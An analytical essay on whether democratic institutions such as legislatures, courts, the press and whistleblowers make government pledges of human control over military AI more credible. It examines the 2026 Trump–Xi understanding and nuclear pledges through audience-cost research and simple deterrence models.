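# Whether democratic institutions make military AI restraint commitments more credible

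## What the pledges promise, and what makes a promise credible

Several governments have made pledges of human judgment, which are public promises that people, and not artificial intelligence (AI) systems, will make certain military decisions. These pledges work somewhat like arms control agreements, in that each side gives up a possible military advantage in the hope that its rivals will do the same. But rivals can use satellites to check for missile silos, and they have no comparable way to check how a military decision was made. They therefore have to judge whether a government has strong enough reasons to keep its pledge. Democracies seem to have stronger reasons, because legislatures, courts, journalists and whistleblowers can expose a broken promise or help punish the leader who broke it. But democracies also keep much of their work on military AI secret, and they have broken or dropped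 promises about weapons before.

### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

The latest pledge between the two leading AI powers is also one of the vaguest. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit to military AI, which he described in several ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," he said. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He immediately added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

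Those are different promises. Under the widest wording, a person takes part in every military decision that AI makes, including aiming a single drone. Under the narrowest, a person takes part in launching a major operation, and the rest of the campaign can run without one. Bessent did not say what counts as "major". "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who reads a machine's order and passes it on is involved in it. The widest wording even assumes that the AI system makes the decision.

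China's official account of the meeting, state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This was Xi's recommendation about AI in general. Xinhua did not present it as something both presidents had agreed, and did not mention military decisions. The phrase was not new, as Stan (2026) had already used it in the headline of *‘Always under human control’*, a story about Xi's talks with Trump in September.

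Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has published agreed terms or explained how the arrangement would work. Yet Washington and Beijing can produce matching texts when they want to. After Xi's state visit to the United States in September, the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), followed a day later and matches it almost word for word, except that it has "AI" where the Americans wrote "SI". The lack of a text in November therefore probably means that the two sides have not agreed on wording. One may still come, since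 Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but the signs are mixed. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Nuclear decisions, weapons, and AI in general

Promises about nuclear weapons have firmer wording. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). This time Beijing also went on record, echoing the point in its official summary of the meeting, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. But the commitment consists of two governments' summaries of one conversation, with no signatures, no means of checking and no terms for withdrawal. It also covers only the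 decision itself. An AI system could detect a supposed attack, estimate how likely the alarm is to be false and lay out the options for a president who has minutes to choose, all without violating the commitment.

The United States, Britain and France had gone further two years earlier, in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which covers warnings and advice as well as the launch itself. The paper is a declaration of policy, so a later government in any of the three countries could drop it without breaching the treaty. The United States added an internal rule in October 2024 through a national security memorandum, which any later president can rescind. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered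 nukes*, the Biden administration's memorandum prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures.

None of these nuclear promises seems to have required its makers to give up much. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) made clear that nobody at Lima was acting on a fear that either country was about to hand its arsenal to a machine. Before a Biden–Xi summit a year earlier, an expert had told Breaking Defense that on this subject "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". That summit still ended without a nuclear pledge, and according to GZERO Media, China kept resisting a public declaration until Lima. Harder limits will probably not come quickly either, given how long the easiest one took.

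For weapons in general, the main American text is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive permits weapons that select and engage targets with no further action by an operator, provided that they pass the required tests and, in most such cases, a review by senior officials. People often misread it as requiring a human to approve every shot. The department decides what level of judgment is "appropriate", depending on the weapon, the target and the setting. As internal policy, the directive binds the department's own staff, but China cannot invoke it and the department can rewrite it. Its vocabulary is also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions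 Don’t Need an Overhaul*, found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, just as the Pentagon was pushing to put AI into more of them.

Britain's contribution of November 2026 is an invitation to others. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a panel of members of Parliament that questions prime ministers, that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office listed the four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

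- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The list does not mention armed forces. Burnham hopes to turn it into a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. He said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but the G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so a compact among its members would depend partly on promises from governments that voters cannot remove in free elections.

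None of these texts is a treaty or an act of a legislature, although members of Congress have proposed writing some of the limits into US law. The texts also deal with different levels of war. Directive 3000.09 applies at the level of the weapon, governing what a drone or missile may do once somebody has switched it on. Bessent's "major military operation" belongs to operational command, where officers decide which forces attack, where and when. Nuclear use, like the decision to go to war, is strategic.

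A limit at one level does little to restrict AI at the others. An army could have a soldier confirm every shot, yet let an AI system run the battle by picking the objectives, moving the units and sending the soldier the target list. Another army could have a general order an offensive and autonomous weapons do all the killing, without violating Bessent's narrowest version. A rival who hears that "humans will stay in control" has to find out which of these armies the speaker means.

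### Why keeping the pledge may be expensive

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would hurt the promiser more than it would help. A rival would be foolish to rely on even a leader's sincere promise if everyone can see that keeping it will become very damaging to the promiser.

A government that secretly breaks a pledge makes a military gain, G, but risks a penalty, C, if it is exposed. The penalty might include lost votes, resignations, angry allies and retaliation by the rival. If the chance of exposure is p, the government can expect to gain from cheating whenever G is greater than p × C. Suppose, for illustration, that G is 10 and C is 30. If the chance of exposure is one in five, the expected penalty is 6, so cheating is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once the chance exceeds one in three, and at an even chance the expected penalty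 is 15.

How soon a breach becomes public also matters. The exposure rate is the chance per year that a secret breach becomes public. At a rate of 5%, a breach has about a 40% chance of becoming public within ten years, but a war may be over within the first year, when the chance is only 5%.

As long as commanders judge better than machines, handing decisions to AI gains nothing, so a pledge of human judgment requires no sacrifice. But G rises as AI improves, and C does not automatically rise with it. Suppose two fleets are in range of each other, both with AI systems that can read the sensors, choose targets and assign missiles within seconds. If one fleet waits three minutes for an officer's approval and the other does not, the officer may never get the chance to give it. Even when there is plenty of time, the pledge loses battles if officers who overrule the machine are wrong more often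 than right.

The rival can foresee this too. Suspecting that its opponent will delegate to AI once fighting starts, it prepares to delegate first, and those preparations increase the opponent's gain from breaking the promise. Bessent denied that any such pressure applies, saying that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American AI laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If a lead in AI matters that much to national security, it is hard to see why it would put no strain on a promise to hold AI back in war.

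American policy in 2026 also suggests that Washington expects large gains from faster machines. In June, Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the country's twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that run US military operations (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, less than two weeks after Bessent's interview, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reported that officials were hurrying the plan along. None of this breaks the understanding that Bessent described, because a person can still launch every major operation.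 But a state that already has the forces, software and headquarters for autonomous war could break it quickly.

G is arguably smaller than this implies. Generals do not want weapons that hit the wrong target, and few heads of government would willingly let software start a war. Where those motives are strong enough, governments will keep the pledge out of self-interest, and Beijing's pledge is as credible as Washington's, with or without a free press. The motives are probably strong enough in the case of nuclear launch but probably not in the case of operational command in a fast conventional war, which is where democratic institutions would have to make a difference.

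### Secret breach and open reversal

A government can break a pledge openly, or in secret while still claiming to keep it. Suppose that published doctrine requires an officer's consent to every strike, but a classified instruction lets the system proceed if the officer has not answered within five seconds. A rival that had planned for a slower opponent would have no warning and no chance to catch up. Even if no such instruction exists, the rival may spend heavily in case it does, and the pledge then fails to bring about the restraint it was meant to secure.

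An open reversal is a public withdrawal, rewriting or suspension of the promise. The rival at least knows that the promise has changed, but it fears having held back for nothing. How much the announcement helps depends on how long each side needs to adjust. A government that has kept the human approval step as a software setting could remove it in an afternoon, while a rival that took the pledge seriously and never built the equivalent system might need years. A reversal may also be lawful, since nothing in the texts above would stop one.

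Reinterpreting a pledge falls between openly reversing it and secretly breaching it. Government lawyers might conclude that an operation is not "major" if it lasts less than a day, or that human involvement includes nominal approval, meaning a sign-off by someone without the time, information or freedom to refuse. If the government publishes that reading, it has openly reversed itself, but if it classifies the reading and keeps repeating the old slogan, a rival has good reason to call that a secret breach.

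Secret breaches and open reversals of a promise call for different democratic checks. A journalist can reveal a secret breach but has nothing to reveal when a president publicly announces a reversal. In that case, a rival has to hope that a legislature or court can block it, or that voters will object. Elections can also make reversals more likely by bringing in leaders who never made the promise and may have campaigned against it. A country could therefore be very bad at hiding a breach and still be quite likely to abandon its promise openly.

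### Four institutions and one comparison

"Democratic institutions" here means four things. A legislature can write a pledge into law, refuse to fund systems that would break it and question officials. Courts can order a government to obey such a law, if someone can sue. A free press can publish evidence of a breach against the government's wishes. Protected whistleblowers can supply that evidence. They are soldiers, officials and contractors who can report wrongdoing without losing their jobs or liberty.

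The strength of these checks varies by country. Britain has an outspoken press and a House of Commons that can bring down a government, but an official prosecuted for leaking under the Official Secrets Act 1989 cannot use the public interest as a defence. The US Congress controls military spending in detail, but a president does not need its confidence to stay in office. Treating democracy as a single quality that a state has or lacks would hide these differences, which a careful rival would want to know about.

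The question is whether a rival has more reason to believe a democracy than an autocracy when both make the same pledge, in the same words, and face the same military temptation to break it. The Shenzhen meeting is a poor test because the American and Chinese accounts do not contain the same promise. Also, only the American account mentions military decisions, and it rests on remarks in a television interview that no court could enforce.

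Democratic institutions could make a pledge more credible without making it credible outright. In the invented example above, cheating brings a gain of 10 and getting caught brings a penalty of 30. If an autocracy has a 2% chance of exposure, and a free press and protected whistleblowers raise that to 10% for a democracy, the expected penalty rises from 0.6 to 3. The democracy would still gain by cheating, because 3 is less than 10.

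## Why democratic institutions might make a promise harder to break

Writers on foreign policy long considered popular governments unreliable partners. According to Thucydides, the oligarchs who seized power in Athens in 411 BC told Sparta that it could expect better dealings with them than with "the inconstant commons". Lord Salisbury, the late nineteenth-century British prime minister, thought that Britain changed its leaders too often to make military alliances as the continental powers did. Gaubatz (1996) disputed this view in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, arguing, as Machiavelli had, that the cumbersome procedures that make it hard for a democracy to enter a commitment also make it hard to leave one.

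Other political scientists have given further reasons to trust democracies. Applied to a pledge of human judgment, their combined argument has six premises:

1. The pledge is public, and clear enough for people to recognise a breach.
2. Somebody at home can find out about a breach.
3. Those who find out can speak.
4. Voters, legislators or judges care.
5. They can impose a cost while it still matters to the leader.
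6. The rival can see that all this is so.

A government that met every condition but the last might keep its word while its rival went on doubting it.

### From threats to promises

The core of the argument comes from research on threats. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a drawn-out public contest between two leaders who can attack, back down or escalate at any point. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, the political penalty at home for publicly going back on one's word, which grow the longer the contest lasts. The side with the stronger domestic audience is therefore less likely to back down, and its opponent has reason to take its threats seriously. Fearon expected democracies to have the advantage because elections give voters an easy way to remove a leader.

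Fearon later called this "tying hands", as opposed to "sinking costs". Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits the distinction with clearing up confusion between commitment and signalling. A leader who ties hands faces a penalty only if the promise fails, while one who sinks costs uses up resources at the outset, for example by moving troops. In an October 2023 brief, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed governments' public statements on AI policy as one way to tie hands. But a statement does this only if someone would punish the government for breaking it.

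A pledge of restraint is the reverse of a threat, since the leader promises to hold back. Levy, McKoy and colleagues reasoned in *Backing Out Or Backing In?* (2015) that if people punish inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Abraham Lincoln went to war after pledging in his first inaugural address not to invade the South, and Woodrow Wilson did so after campaigning in 1916 on having kept the country out of war.

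Threats also meet three of the six conditions almost automatically: a breach is recognisable, people at home discover it, and they can punish the leader in time. If a president tells a neighbour to withdraw its army by Friday or face attack, everyone can see on Saturday whether the attack came, and the president is still in office to take the blame. With a pledge of human judgment, people may disagree about what counts as a breach, the evidence may sit in classified software, and the leader may have retired before it comes out. The credibility of such a pledge therefore depends mostly on whether these three conditions hold. The other three are easier to meet: democracies are usually strongest on freedom to speak, only one powerful audience has to care, and foreigners can study a democracy's institutions fairly easily.

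### Recognising a breach

If an AI system drew up a week's target list and an officer approved it in ten minutes, critics could call that a breach of Bessent's widest wording, and the government could answer that a human was "involved". Voters would see a dispute over definitions, and would probably punish the leader much less than for an obvious lie.

With fully autonomous weapons, there is at least a specific event to argue about, such as a drone that fired with nobody at the controls. But *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, identifies the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military operation than older autonomous systems served as the most urgent problem. It cites reports that Anthropic's Claude model was in use, through the military's Maven Smart System, during the Iran war. As software supplies more of a commander's information and options,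 the role of human judgment can shrink a little with each update, and nobody may be able to identify a day when the pledge was broken.

Leaders can also influence how recognisable a breach will be. A leader who expects punishment for breaking a promise has a good reason to word it loosely. The institutions that are supposed to make democratic promises credible may therefore make them vaguer, while an autocrat who fears no inquiry can use bold language. A precise promise from a democracy would therefore be more informative. If a government promised that no AI system would fire on a crewed ship without an officer's recorded consent, investigators could check for the record.

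### Finding out and speaking out

*Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) sets out the idea that opposition parties can provide information that makes it hard for a government to misrepresent how willing the country is to fight. The opposition has a motive to speak up if support for war is weak, and if it backs the government instead, its support confirms that a threat is serious.

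This works because politicians know a good deal about the public's willingness to go to war, but they know much less about weapons software. An opposition leader can't announce that a missile system stops waiting for approval after five seconds without learning it from an official briefing or a leak, and may be required to keep the briefing secret.

Slantchev (2004), in *The Watchful Eye*, doubted that voters can learn much from the opposition. In his model, citizens want to remove a leader who pursues bad policies, but the opposition wants office above all. If the government can easily repress its critics, the opposition supports whatever the government does. But when criticism is safe, the opposition may attack good policies as well as bad ones, so voters cannot infer much from the attack. Slantchev found that a free press can partly make up for this, even if its reports are noisy and somewhat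 biased, as long as the government cannot control them.

Potter and Baum, summarising their 2014 article *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places*, gave the opposition a larger role, arguing that independent politicians have to expose foreign policy failures and mass media have to report them to voters. Without both, they concluded, democratic leaders are almost as unconstrained as autocrats. This disagreement matters less for a classified weapons program than for ordinary foreign policy, because neither politicians nor reporters can reveal what they cannot learn.

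The chance that someone exposes a breach therefore depends largely on how many people it involves. Building an autonomous fleet takes thousands of engineers, sailors and suppliers, some of whom may realise that it is meant to fight without human approval. Changing a setting on an existing system might take a dozen people. In both cases, free speech protects the newspaper better than the insider, who may face prison for disclosing classified information. Free speech does give democracies an advantage in exposing breaches, but only once someone has information to disclose.

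### Whether anyone would mind

Even for threats, theorists have struggled to explain why voters would punish a leader who fails to follow through. Schultz pointed out that bluffing can be a sensible strategy. Fearon argued that voters punish leaders because they value national honour. Another proposal is that voters see a broken commitment as a sign of incompetence, but Schultz noted that this doesn't explain why a leader who never made the threat would seem any more competent.

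Slantchev's version of the penalty may not deter a leader from breaking a pledge of human judgment. He assumed that citizens punish a leader for choosing a policy they would have rejected if they had known what the leader knew. If an AI system saves a warship and its crew by firing without waiting for an officer, many voters who learn of it may conclude that they would have allowed it too. If the system instead sinks a ferry, the leader may be ruined, but mostly because of the deaths rather than the broken pledge. A leader who is confident in the machine will expect the first outcome and give little weight to the second.

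History and surveys provide only modest evidence that voters punish leaders for breaking promises. Voters re-elected Lincoln in 1864, during the war he had pledged not to start. The survey experiment by Levy and colleagues found a penalty for entering a conflict after promising to stay out, but a 2022 replication, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, did not. If a government reversed a commitment openly, no journalist would need to uncover it, but the argument would still fail if the public were indifferent.

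Legislators may object to a broken promise even when voters do not. In *Democratic Commitments*, Lisa Martin argues that legislatures influence international cooperation mainly when agreements are implemented, according to a review by Alm and Burkhart (2000). Governments usually need laws or money to carry out their promises, so a bargain that lacks support in the legislature is worth little to other states. When legislators have a formal part in making a commitment, other states can expect them to help carry it out. In one of Martin's cases, American attempts to use food aid in ways that required long-term commitments failed without support from Congress.

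This account fits pledges of restraint imperfectly. Restraint requires no appropriation, so a president can promise it without asking the legislature for anything. Breaking the promise does require money, but legislators can refuse to provide it only if they know what it is for. No legislature enacted the current pledges, so members also have less of their own authority at stake if a leader ignores one.

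Gaubatz suggested that organised groups can help check whether a government keeps its promises. He expected German environmentalists, for example, to monitor their government's compliance with a ban on exporting hazardous waste. Arms control campaigners might do the same for military AI, but they can't observe changes to classified software the way environmentalists can watch waste shipments at a port.

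### Punishment in time

Democratic leaders tend to have shorter tenures than autocrats, which gives them less time in which to be caught breaking a promise. Gaubatz conceded that their tenures are shorter but thought that orderly succession more than made up for this. Policy changed far less when Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter than when Ayatollah Khomeini replaced the Shah of Iran. Democratic leaders can also bind their successors, who inherit a legal duty to honour treaties. Lipson's *Why Democratic Bargains Are Reliable* (2003) bases trust in democracies on their constitutions, open politics and electorates, and also treats leadership succession as a structural advantage.

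Those arguments are strongest for treaties, and no existing pledge of human judgment is a treaty. These pledges therefore lack most of the legal continuity that Gaubatz relied on, while democracies still change leaders often.

For example, voters could not punish Trump for breaking the Shenzhen understanding by denying him another term, because the US Constitution bars him from being elected president again. They could punish his party, but that would deter him only as far as he cared about its future. His term also ends in January 2029, and a secret breach might not be exposed by then. If the United States had begun one on the day of the meeting, the chance of exposure before he left office would be about 20% at an exposure rate of 10% a year, and about 4% at a rate of 2%. Xi faces no term limit, so more of any future penalty could fall on him personally, if anyone in China were able and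 willing to impose it.

### What the rival can see

A democracy has difficulty informing its citizens without also informing foreigners because, as Gaubatz observed, any embassy can subscribe to the major newspapers. *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, a 1993 article on Japan and the United States, likewise argues that domestic politics affects how well other countries can monitor whether a state keeps its agreements.

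The rival can easily observe the general strength of the institutions, though. A Chinese analyst can read American law, watch congressional hearings and count the leaks in the press. But if the press reports no breach of the pledge, the analyst cannot tell whether there was none or whether one was kept secret.

Autocracies have audiences as well. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that most autocrats depend on officials, officers or party members who can remove them. Those elites create audience costs only if they can coordinate, they disapprove of backing down, and foreigners can see that they might act. Soviet leaders ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the cooperation of the secret police, which he did not control. Members of Argentina's military junta removed three of their own leaders between 1976 and 1983. Elites had no such chance under Stalin or Saddam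 Hussein, who controlled the security services themselves.

Members of a ruling party or junta may know more about a secret weapons program than voters in a democracy do, but they have little reason to punish a breach that strengthens their own armed forces. They may well resent a humiliating retreat from a public threat. Weeks's argument therefore narrows the democratic advantage more for public threats than for secret breaches of restraint.

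### A model of when a secret breach pays

A short calculation shows how discovery and timing interact. The numbers are an illustration, not estimates. Let h be the exposure rate, C the cost to the leader if the breach comes out, r the yearly rate at which the leader discounts the future, and L the leader's yearly chance of leaving office. Assume for now that leaving office ends all danger of punishment. If the breach brings a one-off gain of G, the leader has reason to refrain only if

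C × h / (h + r + L) ≥ G

The fraction replaces the simple chance of exposure, p. Without discounting, it would be h / (h + L), the chance that exposure comes before the leader leaves office. Discounting lowers it, because a scandal in ten years worries a leader less than one next month. The table uses C = 100 and r = 5%. Its last column covers a breach that brings a steady benefit every year until it is exposed.

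| Government | h | L | Largest one-off gain deterred | The same, if the leader's party pays later | Largest yearly gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, leaky program | 10% | 20% | 28.6 | 66.7 | 10 |
| Democracy, tightly held program | 2% | 20% | 7.4 | 28.6 | 2 |
| Autocracy | 1% | 5% | 9.1 | 16.7 | 1 |

The democracy with the leaky program deters a one-off breach about three times as well as the autocracy. The democracy with the tightly held program does slightly worse than the autocracy, even though its secrets come out at twice the rate. Its leader stays in office for five years on average, compared with twenty for the autocrat, and so is much more likely to have left before a breach is exposed. With these rates of turnover, the democracy needs an exposure rate at least two and a half times the autocracy's to deter a breach equally well.

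C may also not be equal for the two governments. Slantchev cites Schultz's point that democratic leaders are easier to remove but usually suffer much less for it than fallen autocrats, who may lose more than their jobs. If C were 200 for the autocrat, he would be deterred from breaches that gain him up to 18.2. If the ruling elite did not mind the breach at all, C would be close to zero and so would the deterrence.

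Turnover matters less if a breach can still harm others after the leader has left. A party may lose the next election over its former leader's deception, or a defence ministry may lose the legislature's trust. If the leader cares about those losses as much as about personal ones, L disappears from the formula and the condition becomes C × h / (h + r) ≥ G. The tightly held democracy then deters breaches that offer gains of up to 28.6, rather than 7.4. If the leader gives later losses half as much weight, the limit is 18. Strong parties and permanent institutions could therefore make up for short tenures, but only if they can influence the decision before the breach or the leader is loyal enough to protect them.

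The result changes again if the leader benefits by b per year from the breach until it is exposed or the leader leaves office. The expected gain is b / (h + r + L) and the expected penalty is C × h / (h + r + L). The denominators cancel, so the leader has reason to refrain if h × C is at least b. Turnover no longer affects the decision because leaving office ends both the benefit and the risk of a penalty. Even with the tightly held program, the democracy now deters breaches that yield up to 2 a year, compared with 1 for the autocracy.

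Democratic institutions should therefore be more useful against an ongoing secret program, which saves money or adds military strength year after year, than against a sudden decision to hand control to AI in the first hours of a war. A leader who makes that sudden decision gets most of the benefit before journalists start asking questions.

A promise also becomes harder to keep as the gain from breaking it, G, grows. Moon and Souva (2016), in *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, argued that audience costs can help when states are uncertain about each other's intentions, but that theory gives no reason to expect them to help with commitment problems, where a promise that suits a state today may not suit it later. That seems too strong for a pledge of restraint, since a large enough penalty can hold a leader to an inconvenient promise, but the penalty has to stay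 large enough as G grows. If G starts at 10 and grows by a fifth each year as AI improves, it passes 28.6 in the sixth year, and the penalty no longer deters even the democracy with the leaky program.

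## What the evidence on threats, alliances and rivals' beliefs shows

Nobody has measured how often countries are caught breaking a pledge of human judgment, or what penalties they actually face. Political scientists have studied whether democracies' threats work, whether voters punish leaders who go back on their word, whether democracies keep their treaties, and what foreigners expect of them. Most of these studies deal with promises to fight, so their results may not hold for a promise to fight more slowly than a country could.

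### Whether democracies' threats work better

Early statistical evidence suggested that democracies' threats were more credible. Schultz used the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which covers threats and uses of force between states since 1816, to measure how often targets responded with a military move of their own. Targets should resist less often when they believe a threat, and they resisted democracies less often.

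Weeks got the same result for 1946–1999 when comparing democracies with all other regimes as a group. But most of the gap disappeared once Weeks sorted the autocracies by type, mainly using the political scientist Barbara Geddes's categories. In a personalist regime, the leader controls the security services and decides who gets high office, while in a single-party regime the party controls careers and can restrain the leader. The table gives Weeks's predictions for a dispute over policy between otherwise typical states.

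| State that started the dispute | Predicted chance that the target resisted |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Democracies less than three years old did almost as badly as personalist regimes. Weeks argues that this is because foreigners cannot yet tell whether anyone will follow the new rules. But the estimate for these democracies is imprecise enough that its margin of error overlaps with the figure for stable democracies.

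Downes and Sechser argued in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that data of this kind cannot show whose threats work, because they contain so few threats. Barely 10% of the cases in one standard dataset, and under 17% in another, involved a coercive threat. A coastguard that seizes a foreign trawler, for example, has used force without threatening anybody. If the trawler's government does not respond militarily, a researcher who counts military responses will record a success for the coastguard's country, even though it demanded nothing and the other side conceded nothing.

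Downes and Sechser then examined more than 200 actual threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states. This undermines Schultz's result, but it also weakens Weeks's, since both relied on the same measure of resistance. If that measure is bad, the table above is poor evidence that single-party regimes are as credible as democracies.

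The newer result also has a selection problem. Leaders tend to avoid making threats they expect to abandon, as Schultz recognised, so the threats on record are not a random sample. A government with very credible threats might often get its way without making one, and the threats it did make would go to the most stubborn opponents. Equal success rates could therefore hide a real difference in credibility. Still, a large democratic advantage should have produced some difference in success rates across 200 cases.

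Potter and Baum thought the results were muddled because researchers had treated all democracies as alike. They examined disputes from 1965 to 1999. They measured the strength of the opposition by the effective number of parties in parliament, which gives large parties more weight, and access to the media by the number of televisions per 1,000 people. Targets of countries with many parties resisted less as television ownership in those countries rose. Television ownership made no difference in countries with few parties, nor did the number of parties where televisions were scarce.

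This fits their theory that credibility requires both. The United States ranks near the bottom of their scale of opposition because only two parties matter in Congress, so by their results its many televisions should have added little to its credibility. Counting parties is a crude way to measure opposition, since a single large party that expects to win the next election may attack a government harder than five small ones. The study also used the measure of resistance that Downes and Sechser criticised.

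In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Snyder and Borghard examined historical records of crises since 1945 and found hardly any leaders who felt trapped by their own public threats. Leaders usually thought it unwise to commit themselves unambiguously, so they left themselves a way out. Domestic audiences cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched the leader's earlier statements.

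Both findings probably apply to pledges of human judgment, where the word "major" already gives leaders a way out and voters may forgive a breach that wins a battle. The research on success rates is harder to apply because it measures whether a threat makes its target give something up, usually within weeks. A pledge of human judgment succeeds only if the rival keeps its own weapons waiting for human approval, possibly for decades. The dispute datasets do not record that kind of restraint, so they give no reason to assume that democracies start with an advantage.

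### Whether voters punish a broken word

Experiments can show how people react to a broken commitment without waiting for a leader to break one. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge a president in an invented crisis. Some read that the president stayed out, while others read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The country did not intervene in either version, but respondents disapproved more of the president who made an empty threat, especially if they were politically active or the escalation was more serious.

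*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* (IR stands for international relations) tests whether results like this hold outside the United States. The researchers repeated a later version of the experiment, by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger, with about 14,000 people in seven democracies. They also repeated an experiment that bears more directly on restraint in war. Participants read about torture as a way to get information from captured fighters, and some also read that torture violates international law their country had committed to by treaty.

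| Country | Change in approval of a leader who made an empty threat (7-point scale) | Change in support for torture after learning of the treaties (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.25 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.14 |
| Japan | −0.65 | −0.11 |
| United States | −0.64 | −0.23 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| India | −0.29 | −0.09 |
| All seven | −0.66 | −0.19 |

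The public punished leaders for empty threats in every country, so the effect is not uniquely American. But the new American estimate was less than half of the 1.36 points that Kertzer and Brutger had found among 451 Americans, and the Indian estimate was less than half of the new American one. A rival should therefore not assume that all democratic publics punish empty threats equally harshly.

It is also unclear how much of the penalty is for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger had pointed out that people may dislike a leader for making a threat in the first place, because it seems belligerent. In the seven-country study, the reaction to the threat itself was negative in some countries and positive in others. A leader who breaks a pledge of restraint began with a peaceful statement, not a threat, so voters could object only to the inconsistency or to the new policy.

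The torture experiment avoids that problem because it tests a promise not to do something useful in war. Knowing about the promise slightly reduced people's support for torture. Relative to the spread of answers, the effect was about two-fifths as large as that of an empty threat. The comparison is rough because one experiment asked about a leader and the other about a practice.

A public that punishes empty threats severely does not necessarily respond strongly to promises of restraint. Germans reacted most strongly to the empty threat and least to the treaties. One reason may be that most Germans already opposed torture, so the treaties could change few minds. But Brazilians opposed it about as strongly and still reacted three times as much to the treaties. Nigerians reacted most to the treaties, although their reaction to the empty threat was weaker than in most of the other countries.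 With only seven countries, these differences could have many causes, but evidence about threats is evidently a poor guide to how a public will respond when its government breaks a promise of restraint.

The effects may also be smaller for military AI than for torture. Many people consider torture wrong whatever a treaty says. They may not feel strongly about whether an officer or a computer approved a missile launch, in which case almost their only reason to consider a breach serious would be that it broke a promise.

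In all these experiments, the researchers told people what had happened. Voters would have to learn of a real secret breach from somebody else, while the government disputed the story. The results therefore help estimate how large a penalty might be once everyone agrees on the facts, but not how likely that agreement is. Even with agreed facts, the surveys on broken promises to stay out of a conflict have produced conflicting results.

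### Promises to allies

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that nondemocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their alliance treaties when war came. This is the best direct evidence that democracies keep burdensome military promises more often. But Leeds also found that major powers were more likely to violate their treaties, and explained both findings in a similar way, arguing that these states suffer less from breaking an agreement. The United States is a democracy and a major power, so the first finding makes its promises look more reliable than average and the second makes them look less reliable. Both findings make China's promises look less reliable, because it is a major power and not a democracy.

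*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* found that allies did what they had promised about 75% of the time. Calculating a figure like this requires a close reading of the treaties, because many apply only to a war with a particular enemy or in a particular region, and many do not require an ally to fight. A researcher who ignored those limits would count some governments as breaking promises they had never made. It is easy to make a similar mistake with the Shenzhen understanding, because Bessent has worded it in different ways.

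Leeds also found that states often broke their commitments after their power or policymaking process had changed. Either change could happen to a country that has made an AI pledge. A country that promised restraint when its systems were worse than its rival's may regret the promise after overtaking the rival. This could happen quickly, because military AI can improve much faster than an army can grow.

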